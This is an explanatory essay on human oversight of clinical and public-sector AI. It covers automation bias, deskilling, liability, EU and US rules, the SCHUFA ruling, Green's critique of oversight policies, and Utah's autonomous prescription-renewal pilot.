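| Earlier practice | Right diagnosis |
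|---|---|
| AI that only asked about their reasoning | 24.6% |
| AI that gave answers on request | 14.4% |
| No AI | 9% |

The students who had to reason with a machine's guidance did best. Those who could ask it for answers did no worse than those who had worked alone, which is evidence against the simple view that getting answers from a machine prevents learning. However, one case is a limited test, and the results cover only 389 of the 496 students who entered the experiment.

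AI may even help beginners build this skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI detection got better results in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. Only six endoscopists took part, so the difference could easily reflect the individuals rather than their training.

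### When a loss of skill matters

Whether it matters that doctors lose a skill depends on what they still need it for. Suppose AI raises an endoscopist's detection rate by eight points, roughly the average in the 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, and works on 99 days out of 100. On the remaining day, her detection rate is six points lower than if she had never used AI. Over the 100 days, her average is nearly eight points higher. Occasional breakdowns are therefore a weak argument against using AI that helps this much, although a long outage or a cyberattack on many hospitals at once would be more serious.

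Lost skill does far more damage when the machine advises and the doctor is supposed to correct it, because she then needs the skill in every case. As it fades, she catches fewer errors, even though the procedure hasn't changed. If a rule divides the cases between them, she keeps practising by deciding her share without help. But she practises only on the cases the rule sends her, and may slowly lose her sense of what a normal scan looks like. If the machine decides alone, hardly anyone practises, yet the hospital still needs skilled people to audit it and to take over if it has to be suspended.

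Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure doctors' performance both with and without AI, and to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. If this practice involves real patients, some of them will get worse care. At the same eight-point difference, an endoscopist who did 100 of her 1,000 examinations a year unaided would miss adenomas in about eight patients in whom she would have found one with the AI.

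Using recorded cases avoids this drawback when the task allows it. A radiologist could read 50 old scans a month without AI and learn the right answers the same afternoon instead of two years later. The hospital could then show her another 50 with the machine's advice, including some of its past errors, and count how many of those errors she catches.

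## Who answers for the decision?

An expert who rarely catches an AI system's errors may still be worth keeping if somebody has to answer for the decision. Answering for it can mean facing the consequences of a mistake, giving reasons for the decision, or having had the right to make it.

Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it. An AI system ranks the patients, a doctor admits the one ranked higher, and the other dies. His family may sue for compensation, ask why he was ranked second, or ask what gave anyone the right to put another patient's life before his. The hospital could pay them in full without being able to explain the ranking, and even a clear explanation would not show that it had the right to choose.

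Liability does not require a person to review each case. A company can pay for the damage its driverless car does, and a hospital could likewise pay for an autonomous system's mistakes. Interpretable models better meet the demand for reasons, because a patient who can read the rule can see how it produced her result. If a doctor simply accepted an opaque model's output, the only reason she can give is that she trusted it.

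The right to choose matters most when a decision sets one person's interests against another's, as when a judge detains a defendant to protect strangers. When a patient chooses between treatments for her own cancer, the right is mostly hers. People can exercise the right to choose in advance by setting rules. For example, a health authority could publish a rule on who gets the last bed, and a machine could apply it, though someone with authority would still have to handle unforeseen cases.

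| Arrangement | Who would pay for a mistake | Who can give reasons | Who weighs one person against another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert decides with advice | The expert or her employer | The expert, if she did more than accept the output | The expert, in each case |
| Machine decides alone | The company or the hospital | Whoever runs it, but only in general terms if it is opaque | Whoever set the threshold |
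| A rule divides the cases | Whoever decided the case or wrote the rule | The expert, for her own cases | Whoever wrote the rule, and the expert in her own cases |
| Interpretable models only | Depends on who makes the final decision | Anyone who can read the model | Whoever chose the model, in plain view |

### European rules on oversight

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and some tools for courts and lenders. The Act's provision on human oversight, *Article 14* (European Commission), requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output in any particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

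Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that matches a system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it does not generally require a person to approve each case. The exception is software that identifies people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law exempts police or border work from this check as disproportionate. So Article 14 alone would probably not stop a hospital from letting a machine clear mammograms, if staff monitored it and could reverse its results.

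None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules after technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as scoring loan applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unaltered older model indefinitely without Article 14 applying.

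*Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the duty concerning automation bias hard to enforce and criticises it for focusing on the companies that provide the systems. A company can warn of the bias in its manual, but the hospital decides whether a radiologist gets 30 seconds or three minutes for each scan. Awareness of the bias may not be enough either, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still accepted many planted errors.

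### A score that in effect decides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the ban applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The exceptions include consent and, as National Law Review notes, necessity for a contract. Even under those two exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

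A lender might try to avoid the ban by having an employee approve each decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, limited this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so their employees' involvement made no difference. Michalsons reports that the court left it to a German court to decide whether a national exemption allows such scoring.

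The judgment deals sensibly with rubber-stamping, but the same reasoning would have an odd result in medicine, which the court did not consider. A good doctor follows a machine more often as it becomes more accurate. If it is right 99.9% of the time, she should hardly ever override it, and to an observer she would look just like the bank's employee. A hospital could prove her independence by having her override the machine more often, but this would harm patients. It would be better to ask whether she had the time, information and power to change the result than to count how often she changed it.

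### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, software that supports a clinician's judgement can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. Under a law of December 2016, it must meet four conditions, which the Food and Drug Administration interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without dictating it. Finally, it must let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

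The guidance also says that the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, give examples:

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
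|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Does not enforce the device rules |
| Predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not enforce the device rules |
| Predicts the same events for the next 24 hours | Device, because the decision is urgent |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device, because it gives a specific, urgent output |
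| Measures or interprets a scan | Device, because it analyses an image |

The FDA reasonably treats urgent software more strictly, because automation bias increases when clinicians have no time to consider other information. But time alone does not solve the problem, since the physicians who accepted planted errors had more than 12 minutes for each case.

The review condition is also easier to meet than it seems. The FDA recommends that companies meet it by describing in plain language how they developed the software, what data they used and how well it performed in studies. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to the individual patient will help clinicians. They can see this easily with a point score. With an opaque model, a doctor may learn a great deal about its training and average accuracy and still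 not know why it recommended a particular drug for a patient.

Software that makes recommendations directly to patients counts as a medical device. A company can therefore sometimes avoid regulation by having its software advise a doctor instead, whether or not she improves the result. This exemption depends on what the company intends the doctor to be able to do, and nobody has to show that she does it.

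### Oversight that people cannot perform

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, had already criticised this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people cannot. Such rules can do harm by making flawed systems look legitimate. An agency that could not defend letting an unreliable program cut people's benefits may get away with it if an official signs each decision. The agency and the company that sold the program can then blame the official when something goes wrong.

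Time pressure makes this worse. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm. Requiring this is better than abolishing oversight, because some experts do improve on the algorithm's decisions. An agency could meet the requirement by testing its reviewers on old cases and publishing the results.

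Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, go further on the use of general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, in policing. They think an officer can oversee a narrow tool, which gives her a score to combine with what she knows about the case. But general-purpose AI writes the whole analysis that she would otherwise have written. To find an error in it, she must already know the right analysis or work it out herself, so a police force that properly reviews the output gets none of the promised savings.

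Checking an AI summary can be quicker than writing one, so the need to check doesn't always cancel out the time saved. If a summary of 300 pages of witness statements cites a page for every claim, an officer can look up 20 claims much faster than she could read the file. But this only finds false claims. To notice that the summary left out the one statement that clears the suspect, she would have to read all 300 pages. The argument that checking takes away the time saved is therefore strong for omissions and much weaker for invented facts. It is also too optimistic to assume that people oversee narrow tools well, since most judges in one study did worse than a risk score when they overruled it.

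Relins and Birks also doubt that a police force can reserve careful review for high-stakes uses. A summary of an incident may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether somebody is in danger. They want police to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is evidence on specific tasks, and an independent body with the power to decide when that evidence is good enough. They report no experiment of their own on how long review takes or how many errors it finds, but a force could measure both.

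### What a named decision-maker adds

The best reply to Green is that a named decision-maker can be valuable even if she doesn't make decisions more accurate. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that if people give up all control, responsibility becomes too unclear to hold anyone accountable. A man who loses his benefits can appeal an official's decision, tell her what she got wrong, and ask a court to make her reconsider. But if nobody made the decision, he may spend months finding out whom to ask.

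This is a good reason to name someone, but that person does not have to approve every case. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year. An official who spent five minutes approving each one would need 833 hours. If the machine decided alone and 2% of people appealed, she could spend an hour on each appeal and need only 200 hours. Each disputed case would get 12 times as much of her time, and she would know what the person thought was wrong.

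Appeals help only people who know they have something to appeal. An applicant knows that the bank refused him a loan, but a woman with a missed cancer has been told that her mammogram was normal and has no reason to question it until she finds a lump. A right of appeal is therefore a much better substitute for human approval of each case in lending or welfare than in diagnosis, where hospitals would have to look for the errors themselves.

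The named person also needs the power to change the decision. Liu and Xu give the example of a physician who disputes an AI's diagnosis. The system must let her change it, and her correction must take effect, or she will be unable to help the patient who holds her responsible.

### Liability for following or overriding advice

A doctor who is responsible for the decision can harm a patient by following wrong advice or by overriding right advice. In a negligence case, a court generally asks whether she acted as a reasonable doctor would have. When a machine outperforms doctors on average, either choice can look unreasonable afterwards. If she followed wrong advice, the patient's lawyer can say she should have used her own judgement, which the FDA's exemption presupposes. If she overrode right advice, the record shows that she rejected the correct answer.

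Her best protection against a lawsuit may therefore differ from the best treatment for the patient. Let *f* be the chance that she loses a lawsuit after following wrong advice, and *o* the chance that she loses one after wrongly overriding right advice. If there are two possible answers and both errors do equal harm, overriding is legally safer for her only when the probability that the machine is wrong exceeds

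*o* / (*o* + *f*)

The patient would want her to override whenever that probability exceeds 50%. Some invented figures show how far the two can diverge:

| Chance of losing after following wrong advice | Chance of losing after overriding right advice | Overriding is legally safer if the machine is wrong with a probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 80% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 40% | 10% | 20% |

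In the top row, a doctor who was 70% sure that the machine was wrong would protect herself by following it. In the bottom row, she would protect herself by overriding a machine she thought was probably right. She has a reason to do what is best for the patient only if the two errors are treated equally and overriding doesn't mean extra paperwork.

Autonomous use would remove this conflict by making the company or the hospital pay. Either could learn from all the system's errors and correct them, which a single doctor cannot do. But a patient might find it harder to prove that an opaque program was defective than that a doctor was careless, unless the law made the company pay without proof of fault. Existing rules offer little guidance because, as epocrates notes, regulation and liability still assume a supervising human. Dividing cases between doctors and the system would at least make a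 doctor answerable only for patients she had assessed, while the hospital answered for the system and the rule for dividing cases.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying out autonomous prescribing under agreements that relax the normal rules for one company at a time. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) set a 12-month term for the agreement. Patients pay $4 for a renewal, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are eligible. The AI may handle only stable treatments that a clinician has already prescribed. According to Medical Economics, it must refer patients to a physician if they report worrying symptoms or it detects a possible drug interaction.

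In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, state senator Kirk Cullimore said the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device". That phrase describes only the start of the pilot, when physicians check renewals before they take effect. Later renewals are an autonomous use of AI, because they go to the pharmacy without a physician's approval.

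Accounts of the initial checks differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says they review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Under the first account, 250 patients spread over 191 drugs would give physicians only one or two chances to check a typical drug in real time.

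Utah's medical licensing board wanted the pilot stopped immediately, Cabrera (2026) reports in *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter calling for suspension, according to the state's reply the next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot was still running months later. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) grants that refills may look like a modest step but urges caution, partly because similar pilots were to follow.

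Suppose that a later pilot went further and let an AI issue new prescriptions, but only for acne and only from a short list of treatments for the skin. The physicians' review might loosen in stages:

| Patients | What physicians review | Serious error rate they could still have missed |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | Up to about 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Decisions, after the fact | Up to about 0.6% |
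| After 500 | A weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column applies the earlier 3/*n* rule, assuming that physicians had found no serious errors by the end of each stage. If the AI made a serious error with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients was affected. An error-free record with 500 patients may therefore be acceptable evidence for letting an AI prescribe from a short list of acne creams, but it would be far too little for letting one prescribe chemotherapy.

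Utah's approach also shows that the law can hold a company accountable without requiring a doctor to sign every prescription. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the state's agreements can provide for compensation to users, civil fines, and a period for the company to fix a problem.

### A licence for the machine

A state cannot keep negotiating a separate agreement for every product. The licence for autonomous clinical AI that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* in May 2026 is a more general solution. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether AI alone will give the best care, so their joint proposal suggests that people can agree on how to control autonomous systems without settling that dispute.

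An FDA discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, open for comments until 19 October 2026, describes a "competency assessment" loosely inspired by how physicians train. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, and its performance would then have to be confirmed in clinical use.

A machine's licence, like a doctor's, could limit which patients the machine treats, and a regulator could suspend the licence. But a company can replace a model overnight, whereas a doctor remains the same person after qualifying. Relins and Birks make this point about policing, saying that a regulator who approves one version learns nothing about its successors. A licence would have to specify which updates require a new test. Suspending a model would also be a much bigger step than suspending a doctor, because one faulty model may be treating patients in hundreds of clinics, all of which would need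 doctors at once.

A licence could settle who pays for a wrong prescription and who has to investigate it, but not who should get the last bed in intensive care. Passing a test of medical competence does not give a doctor or a machine the right to decide whose life comes first.
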